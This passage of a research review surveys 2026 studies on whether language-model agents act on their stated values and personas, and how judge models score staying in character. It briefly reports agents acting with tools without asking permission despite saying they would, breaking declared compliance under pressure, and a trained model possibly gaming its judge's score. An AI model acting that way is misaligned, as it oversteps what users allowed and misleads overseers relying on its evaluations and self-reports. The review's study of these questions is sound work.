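Some of the mismatches may not be contradictions. In one example, a model disagrees with social power at work in India, but chooses to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. A manager could do all this without valuing power over others. Human raters also judged 88% of a sample of the actions correct, so mislabelled actions could account for a noticeable part of a 14% to 19% mismatch rate.

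Shen and colleagues asked whether models act on their values, but the models did not see their stated values when choosing an action. The result therefore shows how well one set of answers predicts another. As in the earlier study by Ai and colleagues, the models also only chose a description of an action and did not carry it out.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave a similar test to ten models and, for comparison, 47 people. Both groups completed a questionnaire on ten basic values and then chose between possible responses to dilemmas from Reddit. In one dilemma, a mother learns that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. She could insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting, focus on the child's enjoyment or appeal to shared family values.

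The questionnaire scores correlated with the choices at .32 for models and .41 for people. With only ten values to correlate, this difference is too small to show that models are less consistent than people. The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of at least .99 between their value profiles. Perhaps they mostly picked whatever seemed the best advice, since an option such as proposing a meeting is sensible whichever value it is supposed to represent.

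Huang and colleagues also tested four models on assigned values. When asked which response fitted a value, the models were right 88.7% of the time. When told to act as someone who held that value, their accuracy fell by at most 6.6% for any model and value. This is a more direct test of acting on a value, because the prompt states the value. The drop in accuracy is much smaller than the low correlations might suggest.

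The answer format can also create or hide a gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that stated preferences match forced choices much better when models can give a neutral answer to the abstract questions. But when models can give neutral answers in the concrete scenarios, many keep answering that it depends, and the correlation falls to around zero or below.

### Stated costs and medical decisions

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from choices instead of asking about it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this idea to medical cases. A model estimated the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate prompt, chose whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers also asked the model how much weight it gave to each kind of mistake.

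A consistent decision-maker picks the option with the lowest expected cost:

- **Diagnose illness:** (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- **Rule it out:** p × cost of a missed illness
- **Defer:** cost of deferring

For example, suppose p is 20% and the penalty is 1 for either a false alarm or a deferral. If the penalty for a missed illness is 10, the expected penalty is 0.8 for diagnosing illness, 2 for ruling it out and 1 for deferring, so the model should diagnose illness. If the penalty for a missed illness is only 3, the expected penalty for ruling it out falls to 0.6, which makes it the best option.

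The table shows how often a model's decision matched the one implied by the costs it stated, and how often it matched the one implied by the costs the researchers inferred from its decisions.

| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

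The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the decisions they are meant to explain. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to reproduce by assuming a very low cost for deferring. Even so, the stated costs predict behaviour poorly, particularly for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Llama's gap nearly disappeared when it stated its costs for a specific patient (60.4%).

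The stated costs weren't in the prompt when the models made their decisions, so these results show that models describe their own decisions badly, not that they disregard their stated priorities. To test whether models could follow stated costs, Yamin and colleagues added specific ones to the prompt. Decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but often by too much or too little. They shifted in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The researchers didn't run the same tests on doctors.

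### When agents have to do the task

The choices described so far were all hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two tasks and then worked on the one they chose. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. They also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user might not want to hear.

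Wang and colleagues argue that these preferences are revealed, not just stated, because the models have to do the work. But they didn't also ask the models to make the same choices hypothetically, so they can't tell whether having to do the work changed the choices. Their study therefore doesn't measure a gap between what the models say they would choose and what they choose.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that models' stated preferences can be very consistent without acting as incentives that affect how the models work. A ranking based on each model's stated choices correctly predicted about 94% of its other choices, averaged over seven models.

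*DelegationBench* (2026) compares models' judgements with their actions. Models first judged proposed actions in 48 scenarios, with the option of asking the user before going ahead. They then faced the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with software tools, and could still ask at any point. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%.

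The more often a model approved an action in a scenario, the more likely it was to use the corresponding tool there (correlations of .41 to .75). The models therefore distinguished between scenarios in a fairly similar way in both tests, but were much more willing to act in the live tasks. The live prompts never mentioned permission and didn't show the proposed action, which may have made asking for permission seem less relevant.

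A high rate of agreement between statements and choices can also hide failures. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents built on three models declared a strong commitment to compliance in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the declarations were equally strong in every run, they couldn't help predict which runs would fail.

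When an agent states a specific decision just before acting, it nearly always follows through. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) initially used a program to search the agents' free text for their decisions, and found mismatches with their actions in 26.4% of cases for a Claude Haiku model and 22.0% for a Gemini Flash-Lite model. The rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8% when the agents marked their decisions with an explicit tag, because most of the apparent mismatches had been errors in extracting the agents' decisions from the text.

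## Whether persona or memory drives what an agent does

An agent consists of a persona description, a set of memories and a trained model. Comparing its statements with its actions doesn't separate the effects of these parts, but a researcher can replace any one of them and leave the others unchanged, which psychologists can't do with people. If an agent with a new persona and its old memories behaves as before, its behavior must come from the memories or the model.

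### Exchanging personas and memories

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, built a closed social world of 50 agents with no assigned task. Each agent had a fixed persona description and a memory that it wrote itself. Each agent woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity, and could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group chats. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.5 122B. At set times the program saved a complete copy of every agent, so the researchers could test the copies without disturbing the world.

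For the transplant experiment, the researchers ran another simulated world with a 51st agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. They then combined this agent with each of 20 ordinary agents to make two hybrids per pair. One hybrid had the ordinary agent's persona and the authoritarian agent's memories, and the other had the authoritarian persona and the ordinary agent's memories. Each hybrid completed a personality battery of 40 tasks, scored on 105 measures, with memories from ten different points in the simulation.

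The researchers reduced the 105 measures to one number, the distance from the average ordinary agent. On this scale, 0 is that average and 1 is the most extreme result from the unmodified authoritarian agent.

| Persona | Memories | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

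If only the persona mattered, the second row would match the first and the third would match the fourth. If only the memories mattered, the second row would match the fourth and the third would match the first. Both hybrids instead landed in the middle, which Alisch and colleagues describe as about 60% of the way to the donor, the agent that supplied the persona or memories. (Individual ordinary agents already lie 0.187 from their own average. Measured from there, the memories moved the recipient 59% of the way and the persona 53%.)

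Memory had only a slightly larger effect than persona. The difference of 0.037 was statistically significant (*P* = .02), and memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. But in the first pair tested, the difference was either +0.020 or −0.020, depending on how the researchers standardised the measures. It seems safer to conclude that persona and memory mattered about equally here. All 20 pairs also used the same world, model and authoritarian donor, and a different donor's persona might outweigh any memories.

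The distance score is also limited because it measures how far an agent is from the average, not how closely it resembles the donor. A hybrid could score 0.6 by moving away from the average in some other direction. In a plot of the results' two main dimensions, the hybrids fell between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale. Reporting each hybrid's distance from the donor would have shown whether it did.

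### Memories written under a persona

Transplanting an agent's memories also transplants part of its persona, whereas transplanting a persona description brings no memories with it. The authoritarian agent wrote its own memories, so its persona influenced what it recorded and how. Alisch and colleagues give the example of an agent with an anxious persona, which would probably be more likely than a task-focused one to record that others had ignored it.

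The slight advantage for memory is therefore weak evidence that an agent's experiences matter more than its persona. The agent receiving the notes may be responding to their authoritarian tone and hardly at all to the events they describe. Matyas and colleagues deliberately conveyed personality through memories, using a program that turned trait scores into childhood memories and then discarded the scores.

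A researcher could separate events from tone by replacing the notes with a neutral log of who said what to whom. If the log affected recipients much less than the original notes did, most of the effect would come from how the notes were written. A researcher could also have a model rewrite the authoritarian agent's notes in an ordinary agent's style, keeping the events the same.

### Transplants in a running world

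Another limitation of the battery is that persona descriptions can change a model's questionnaire answers while barely affecting its behaviour. Alisch and colleagues therefore also restarted the authoritarian agent's world and ran it for another 24 hours. This time they swapped the two agents' conversation histories, the running records of their recent turns, as well as their memories. The table shows how many actions the agents took on the three platforms.

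| Persona | Memories and conversation history | Actions in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 4 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 |

The authoritarian agent had fallen silent before the restart, and the ordinary agent that received its memories and history also fell silent. The researchers conclude that live behaviour followed the transplanted memories and history rather than the persona. The text that the agents wrote before acting supports this conclusion, since in every turn it resembled the donor's text more than the recipient's own.

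The action counts are less clear. The agent with the authoritarian persona did very little with either history, and its 4 actions are much closer to 0 than to 49, so the persona may have kept it inactive. The other hybrid's inactivity could simply be a continued pattern, since a model that reads a long record of turns in which it did nothing is likely to keep doing nothing. That would be an effect of the conversation history, and weak evidence of what an agent's stored memories do.

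A second swap, between two active agents named Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more convincing. With Leonard's memories and history, the agent with Jacquelynn's persona sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 when the researchers left it unchanged. About 37% of the 1,148 went to Leonard's former regular partners and 10% to Jacquelynn's. One of Leonard's partners, Mary, stopped writing to the agent with his persona and began writing to the one with his memories, though she sent it only 30 messages, compared with 574 to Leonard in the run without a swap.

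The researchers also swapped only the personas of these two agents. This changed how active the agents were about as much as swapping their memories and history had, but hardly affected whether they used private messages or public posts. Memories and history appear to matter most for whom an agent contacts and how, which is plausible because a persona description doesn't list friends. But the averages come from six restarted agents, only two of which had swapped personas.

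### When the persona matters more

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, concluded instead that the persona was the dominant influence on the agents' behavior. They ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, and changed the persona file, the model, or the rules and memory settings. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words across personas, from 92 to 216 across five models, and from 66 to 93 across four combinations of rules and memory settings.

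Much of this range follows from what the personas contained. The agent that averaged 9 words had instructions to speak rarely, and the message that woke each persona agent included an instruction to follow its persona file. Wilson and colleagues also only switched memory on or off, which is a much weaker test than transplanting one agent's memory into another. Each setting had only one agent, so some of the smaller effects could be due to chance differences between agents. The results are compatible with those of Alisch and colleagues if a persona mainly controls the behaviour it explicitly describes.

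A software fault allowed a more direct comparison of persona and history. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal assistant called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as someone else. The program included the persona description in the system prompt only on the first turn, so on later turns the model had the conversation history but not the description.

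Fraile Navarro reproduced this deliberately. Without the description, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions after at least one automated status check, for example by treating a message to Paul as meant for someone else. When the program supplied the description every time, the agent failed in none of 20 sessions. Restoring the description made the agent act as Paul again in every session where he tried it, including five where it had already begun to treat Paul as someone else.

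The agent's history could sometimes replace the description. When a conversation with a person that was rich in details about Paul came just before the description disappeared, the agent didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. When a single automated check replaced that conversation, the agent failed in all 10 sessions. The two kinds of exchange differ in content as well as in who started them, so the lack of personal detail, rather than the automation, may have caused the failures.

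The change could also go unnoticed in ordinary conversation. In one test of 10 sessions, Fraile Navarro greeted the agent without using the name Paul, and it replied normally each time. When he then asked who he was talking to, it said it was Claude in every session.

### Contradictory self-images

A persona description can also contradict itself. In 2026, a researcher tested such descriptions on GPT-4o, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The system prompt described the model as, for instance, a single conversation, a stable character or the set of all its running copies. Half of these descriptions contained deliberate contradictions, such as saying that the character persists across conversations and then that it does not extend beyond the current one.

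The model then saw seven descriptions in random order, including its own, and rated from 1 to 5 how much it would like to switch to each. This procedure came from an earlier paper, *The Artificial Self*, in which models strongly disliked the only contradictory description. The new experiment had 4,200 trials, none of which showed a model both the coherent and contradictory versions of the same description.

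Models still rated every coherent description higher, on average, than its contradictory counterpart. But when a model's system prompt contained a contradictory description, the model usually rated that description highest. Averaged over the five models, the description in the prompt ranked first in 36 of 48 combinations of description and alternatives, and second in the other 12.

GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for much of this result, since on average they rated their own contradictory description highest in every combination. GPT-4o seldom mentioned contradictions at all, while Grok often pointed them out in the alternatives but missed them in its own description. GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models favoured their own less often, though they too rated a contradictory description higher when it was theirs. Opus 4.6 routinely noticed the contradictions and often rejected its own description because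 of them, but it sometimes explained them away as a reflection of real uncertainty or as a test it could ignore, which it never did for the alternatives. Grok 4.3 is much newer than GPT-4o, so age alone doesn't explain the difference between models. The experiment didn't include any of the leading models of late 2026.

Here, "stable" means only that a model, when asked once, doesn't prefer a switch. The experiment didn't test whether the model would keep the self-image through a long conversation or act on it. The preference could also come from the prompt's wording, because one of the options repeated the model's own description from the system prompt word for word. Grok often gave this match as its reason for a high rating. Rewording that option without changing its meaning would show whether the model prefers its self-image or just the familiar text.

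Opus 4.6's excuses resemble the rationalising that Festinger described, but the model had no action of its own to justify. The excuses defended a description that someone else had just written into its prompt.

### Talking like a stable self

In all these trials, the model's context contained the whole self-image when it answered. In a longer simulation, the parts may not all be present at once. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) argues that an agent can therefore talk like a stable self without being organised like one. For example, an agent might tell a user that it never stores personal data while its memory program saves every conversation to disk.

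They break an identity into parts, such as a name, a role and a rule, and record which parts are active at each step. A part is active if the relevant text or setting is present in a form that can affect the model's next output. A line in a memory file doesn't count until the program copies it into the prompt. They then look at short stretches of steps, called windows, and calculate two scores:

weak persistence = share of windows in which every part is active at some step

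strong persistence = share of windows in which all parts are active together at one step

Suppose an agent's name is Alice, its role is data analyst and its rule is to protect users' privacy. Its program has room for only one of these in the prompt at a time:

| Step | Name | Role | Privacy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | | |
| 2 | | active | |
| 3 | | | active |
| 4 | active | | |
| 5 | | active | |
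| 6 | | | active |

With windows of three steps (1–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6), every window contains all three parts, so weak persistence is 4/4, or 1. No step contains all three, so strong persistence is 0. A researcher who asked about the name, the role and the rule in separate steps might get three correct answers. But the privacy rule isn't in the prompt at step 5, when Alice might have to decide whether to publish a table of customers. If the program supplied all three parts at step 6, the last window would count towards strong persistence, raising it to 1/4.

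Searching memory for relevant entries can create this gap. For example, a question about investments may not retrieve the privacy rule, because the two have little in common. Perrier and Bennett also prove that retrieval can lower strong persistence, since long passages from memory may push parts of the identity out of the context window.

Strong persistence does not guarantee that an agent will act in character. It only requires the parts to be active together at some step in the window, which may not be the step at which the agent makes its decision. Scoring only the decision steps would be better. In the published version, Perrier and Bennett call joint activity necessary but not sufficient for the parts to govern behaviour together. "Necessary" seems too strong if the parts include only text and settings, because a model may have learned in training to protect privacy without any written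 rule.

The other experiments show further limits. A contradictory description that stays in the system prompt can score 1 for strong persistence, because the score measures whether the parts are present, not whether they are consistent. Paul's name and earlier replies were still in the context window when the agent began to speak as Claude, so text can be present without the model treating it as a description of itself. Perrier and Bennett offer a theory and a way to measure it, but they haven't yet calculated the scores for working agents.

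### In the prompt, the memories or the model?

According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), an agent's view of itself can be located in the current context, external memory or the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The transplants and Paul's case support the first two, because changing the persona description or the memories changed how agents described themselves and behaved while the model stayed the same. But the model receives both as text in the same context window. The persona description usually stays there, in a privileged position, while memories are added and removed.

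The trained model's contribution is harder to isolate. When Paul's persona disappeared, the agent called itself Claude. That could be a default identity from training, or it could come from the rest of the system prompt, which still contained more than 27,000 characters of the program's own instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides more direct evidence for a trained default. It links models' usual assistant character to a direction in their internal activity, and finds that deliberate prompts and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from that character.

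*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* kept the persona and memory text fixed and changed the model, using three models in 5,760 runs. The persona described an assistant that never bends the rules, and the memories recorded three occasions on which it had resisted pressure to bend them. This text made one model much more compliant but had a negligible effect on the other two. Some changes of model significantly altered the agent's decisions, while others made no measurable difference. The agents declared their compliance equally strongly throughout, so their stated self-image stayed the same even when a change of model altered their behaviour.

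An agent's stated self-image comes mostly from text in the prompt, which the program takes from a persona description or from memory. When that text is missing, the agent uses a default from training. How far the agent acts on its stated self-image depends much more on the model, so a researcher who finds that an agent acts out of character should repeat the test with the same text and a different model.

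## Judge models that score whether an agent stays in character

Staying in character doesn't produce a number that researchers can simply record, as a payment in a trust game does. To check whether a shy character stayed shy through forty lines of conversation, researchers can have people read the transcript, but they often have a judge model score it instead. A low score may then mean that the agent broke character or that the judge model scored the transcript incorrectly.

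### Setting up a judge

A researcher first decides whether to give the judge model the persona description and the whole transcript, the transcript alone, or the persona and a single line. Without the persona, the judge can't detect the contradiction when a character who is supposed to be an only child mentions her sister. A single line doesn't show whether the conversation gave the character a reason to change.

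The rubric then divides "in character" into narrower questions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) used pass-or-fail checklists and converted the share of items passed into a score from 1 to 5. They gave separate scores for whether a response reflected the assigned role's perspective and whether its style stayed the same across turns. Other researchers ask the judge model for one rating, explain what each number means, and sometimes add scored examples.

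Judge models choose words partly at random, so researchers often average scores from several runs. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), Zhang, Tan and colleagues averaged three scores per answer, then repeated the scoring with two other judge models. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges gave identical scores on repeated runs 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, but this doesn't show that people would agree with those scores.

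Checking a judge model requires human ratings, preferably from several people, since their agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-playing agents correlated .82 and .84 with those of two human annotators, who correlated .88 with each other. This is a good result, because the judge agreed with each annotator almost as closely as they agreed with each other. The check in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) is weaker, because the only annotator was one of the paper's authors. On a five-point scale, the judge was within one point of this person's rating 94% of the time but gave the same rating only 64% of the time. Even two raters who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

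For yes-or-no labels, researchers often correct for chance with a kappa statistic:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge model and a person each call 90% of lines in character. They would agree on 82% of lines by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 90%, κ is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about .44.

### One transcript, scored twice

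Suppose an agent is given the persona of Tomas, who is shy and careful with money. A colleague invites him to her birthday dinner, and he asks how many people are coming. When she says about twenty, he promises to come for an hour. At the dinner, he offers to buy dessert for the whole table.

The rubric has two scales. The first runs from 1 (clearly outgoing) to 5 (clearly shy), with 3 meaning no clear evidence. The second runs from 1 (clearly free with money) to 5 (clearly careful with it). Tomas should score 5 on both, so the average measures how well he stays in character. The scores below are made up but plausible for a judge to give.

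| What the judge reads | Shy | Careful with money | Average | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | He may just be busy that evening, and he spends freely |
| Transcript and persona | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | The crowd makes him nervous, and dessert is a rare treat for a friend |

Tomas behaves the same way in both cases, but his score is 1.5 points higher when the judge knows the persona. That judge interprets ambiguous remarks as signs of shyness and excuses the dessert.

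Hiding the persona also has a drawback, because a judge that isn't given the information that Tomas is careful with money has no basis for marking the dessert as a lapse. The judge could instead rate Tomas's traits without seeing the persona, and a program could then compare those ratings with the persona. The judge would still need the persona to check facts such as Tomas's job. A researcher could also give the judge a false persona that describes Tomas as outgoing and generous. If the same transcript scores well against both the real and false personas, the judge is interpreting the text to fit whichever persona it is given.

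Some evidence suggests that this kind of information affects judges. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that judges gave higher ratings when the prompt included the average human score as a target. An expected score is a stronger hint than a persona, so the effect of a persona may be smaller. In *The Severance Problem* (2026), the researchers did not show the judge which system prompt had produced a response, because the judge might have favoured responses that matched the prompt's structure.

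### Guessing the persona from the conversation

In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) assigned pairs of agents a high or low level of each Big Five trait and had them debate topics such as nuclear energy without mentioning the traits. Judge models then guessed each debater's levels from the transcript alone. The researchers told the judges in the prompt that people had written the text, to reduce any bias against machine-written text.

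Three of the judges, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, recognised high agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness with more than 90% accuracy, but were much worse at recognising low levels of the same traits. For extraversion and neuroticism, they often missed the high levels instead. A fifth judge, DeepSeek 67B, gave invalid answers more than 40% of the time, so the researchers left it out of the accuracy results.

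High accuracy on one level of a trait means little by itself, because a judge that calls every debater agreeable will find all the agreeable ones and none of the disagreeable ones. The debate format may encourage such uniform ratings, since agents that answer each other's arguments in tidy sentences probably seem agreeable, open and conscientious whatever their persona. The judges also often disagreed with each other, with kappas from .097 to .699. Agreement was lowest on extraversion, where no kappa exceeded .287.

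Because no people rated the traits, the study can't show whether the agents failed to express them or the judges failed to detect them. A separate analysis based on word counts matched the assigned level of openness at most 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The published judge prompt also mistakenly includes neuroticism twice and leaves out conscientiousness. If the researchers used that version, the results for conscientiousness are hard to interpret.

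*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judge models can recognise who is speaking, a simpler skill than scoring whether an agent stays in character. The judge reads two turns of dialogue from a novel, script or video and picks the second speaker from four or five described roles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while 20 people averaged 90.8%.

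The 22-point gap isn't a direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues kept only dialogues for which another model, Qwen-max, gave the correct role at most 50% confidence, and the people answered a sample of questions that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. The result shows that people can often answer questions that a model gets wrong, but it doesn't show how often judge models fail on ordinary dialogue.

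In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Gemini attributed the reply to Hermione because it sounded measured, although Harry's thought pointed to Ron. A judge model that relies on style in this way might also reward an agent for sounding like its character even when it does something the character never would.

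Most judges read transcripts with the speakers labelled, so Zhou and colleagues seem to go too far in calling speaker recognition a prerequisite for judging role-play. They also tested possible improvements. Adding scored examples helped somewhat, though the gains had mostly levelled off by five examples. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs barely helped, and further training on role-play data made two models worse at the task.

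### Scoring each line against the persona

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used all three kinds of evidence a judge might need. Their agents played a chat partner, a student or a patient in therapy, and Llama 3.1 70B scored them in three ways:

- **Persona:** the judge reads the persona and one line without its context, and decides whether the line contradicts the persona. The score is the share of lines that don't.
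- **Earlier lines:** the judge reads the conversation without the persona and lists any of the agent's earlier lines that conflict with the current one.
- **Questions:** the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona. The agent answers them during the conversation, and the judge compares its answers with the correct ones.

These scores can differ greatly. When Llama 3.1 8B played a chat partner, 99% of its lines fitted what it had said before, but only 62% fitted the persona. An agent can therefore be consistent with its earlier lines without matching its assigned persona. Some of the gap may also come from judging errors, because a line such as "I feel much better today" can look like a contradiction when it is judged without the surrounding conversation.

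To check the judge, the researchers had thirty people rate snippets of dialogue from 1 to 6 and counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the human raters, with kappa in brackets.

| Role | Persona | Earlier lines | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 74.6% (.50) | 94.3% (.47) | 49.6% (.50) |
| Student | 90.0% (.70) | 89.8% (.71) | 71.9% (.46) |
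| Patient | 88.2% (.45) | 89.8% (.67) | 78.2% (.44) |

The highest percentage agreement, 94.3%, comes with one of the lower kappas. Nearly all chat lines fit the earlier ones, so a judge that always answered "consistent" would also agree with people most of the time.

In one entry, the paper reports 49.6% agreement and a kappa of .50, which can't both come from the same calculation on the same ratings. With two labels, chance agreement is at least 50% under this form of kappa, so 49.6% agreement should give a kappa below zero. The paper's average kappas are also inconsistent. In the tables, they are .552 between the judge and people and .303 among people, but in the text they are .400 and .063.

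Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that their judge model is more reliable than human raters, because it agreed with the raters more often than they agreed with each other. That doesn't follow if they compared the judge with the raters' majority opinion. A majority cancels out individual mistakes, so a careful rater might also agree with it more often than two raters agree with each other. A fair comparison would measure how often each rater agrees with the majority of the others.

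Abdulhai and colleagues chose the persona score for training because they considered it closest to human judgement, although in their table the score based on earlier lines matches human ratings slightly better on average. Training Llama 3.1 8B to maximise the persona score raised it by between 20.6% and 58.5%, depending on the role. But a model rewarded by a judge may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, for instance by repeating facts from its persona, so the score is no longer an independent measure. People's ratings of ten conversations did support the improvement. Abdulhai and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may penalise justified change, since a therapy patient who never feels better would score very well.

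### When a vegetarian orders a cheeseburger

A judge can also miss an obvious contradiction. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from research on how people read. The stories in each pair differ in only one passage. In one version, for example, Mary is a vegetarian, so she acts out of character when she later orders a cheeseburger.

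The models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7, with 30 variations of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B did best, averaging 6.47 for coherent stories and 4.61 for contradictory ones. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 6.63 and 6.61, so it hardly distinguished them. Every model's average rating for contradictory stories was above the neutral score of 4, and asking the models to answer true or false instead didn't help.

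A simple classifier could still tell the two versions apart with at least 80% accuracy, using the models' internal activity just after the contradictory sentence. By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%. A judge that scores a long transcript only at the end may therefore miss a lapse that it would have reported straight away, though the researchers didn't test this.

De Langis and colleagues also argue that models are less sensitive to broken character traits than to events that don't suit their setting, such as old jeans at a formal restaurant. The ratings don't test this, because the published results don't separate the two kinds of story. Part of the argument rests on the perplexity of the critical sentence (higher means more unexpected to the model). For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7 in the original stories about traits and from 16.0 to 31.3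 in those about settings. The absolute increase is larger for settings, but perplexity nearly doubled in both cases. Averaged over the six models, it rose by a factor of about 1.8 for traits and 1.9 for settings. Broken traits were harder for the classifier to detect, so the claim may still be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than the absolute increases in perplexity suggest.

These tests probably exaggerate how often a judge scoring an agent against its persona would miss such a lapse, since the judge's prompt usually includes the persona and instructions to look for conflicts. All six models are also much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

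### A coherent game with a changing secret

Even a perfect judge would sometimes find nothing wrong. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, first presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. The model secretly chose one of ten numbers or one of ten things, such as a panda, and answered yes-or-no questions from a second model. After each turn, the researchers asked which item the model had chosen, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't influence later answers in the game.

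The drift rate is the number of times the reported choice changed divided by the number of turns. A separate judge looked for contradictions in the answers.

| Model | Numbers: drift rate | Numbers: games with contradictions | Things: drift rate | Things: games with contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
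| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a different number after every turn, yet the judge found no contradiction in any of its games. This is possible because several secrets can fit the same answers. A model that has said only that its secret is an animal with some white on it can switch from a polar bear to a panda without contradicting itself. Seed 1.6 had the lowest drift rate with numbers, but the judge found contradictions in 43% of its games, so a coherent transcript is weak evidence that the secret stayed the same.

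The model was told to choose a number without revealing it, so the choice never appeared in the conversation. On the next turn the model had only the conversation to work from, and it may have produced a number that fitted the answers so far, so "changing its mind" may be the wrong description. Luo and colleagues report that the drift occurs unless the chosen target is in the model's context.

The same could happen with a character's unstated motives. An agent might help a colleague out of friendship in one scene and in the hope of promotion in the next, and a judge that reads only the dialogue couldn't tell. Writing the motive into the agent's private notes would make it more stable and give the judge something to check. Asking the agent about its motive in a copy of the conversation would also help, but the answer would be another self-report, and the question might give the agent a motive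 it didn't have before.

### Misses, false alarms and shared biases

A judge model misses a lapse when the transcript contains a contradiction that it doesn't flag. Asking about one trait at a time, soon after the relevant line, should reduce misses, but more pointed questions can also cause false alarms. To measure both, a researcher could follow de Langis and colleagues and make two copies of a transcript that differ only in a planted lapse. This gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate without human ratings, but planted lapses may be more obvious than the ones agents make on their own.

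False alarms are common enough to need their own check. In tests by de Langis and colleagues, one reasoning model flagged it as odd that a character exercised before and after his walks, much as Sandra's conflict detector flagged her choice between two equally good products. The rubric in *EvolvingWorld* (2026) addresses some false alarms by separating arbitrary changes of motivation from those explained by events in the scene. A researcher could also require the judge to quote both the persona line and the act that conflicts with it. But a judge that looks for explanations may raise fewer false alarms and still miss more real lapses because it excuses them, as with Tomas and the desserts.

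A judge can also share biases with the model it scores. Researchers usually address this by using a judge from another developer. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025), for example, a Gemini model judged agents built on an OpenAI model. This prevents a model from favouring its own style, but doesn't remove biases that most models have in common. Contreras also took this precaution, but the judges still agreed with the models' self-reported responsiveness more than people did. Zhang and colleagues' results seem to count against a shared bias, because their agents' self-reports correlated .69 to .80 with multiple-choice answers scored by a program, but only .59 to .71 with free answers scored by a judge. However, the multiple-choice format is closer to a questionnaire, which could explain the difference even if the judge and agents shared a bias.

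Human raters are the best check on shared biases, particularly if they don't know what result to expect. In *PERSONA* (2026), three experts rated responses without seeing how strongly the researchers had pushed the model towards each trait. But people have biases too, and may disagree about what a shy person would do.

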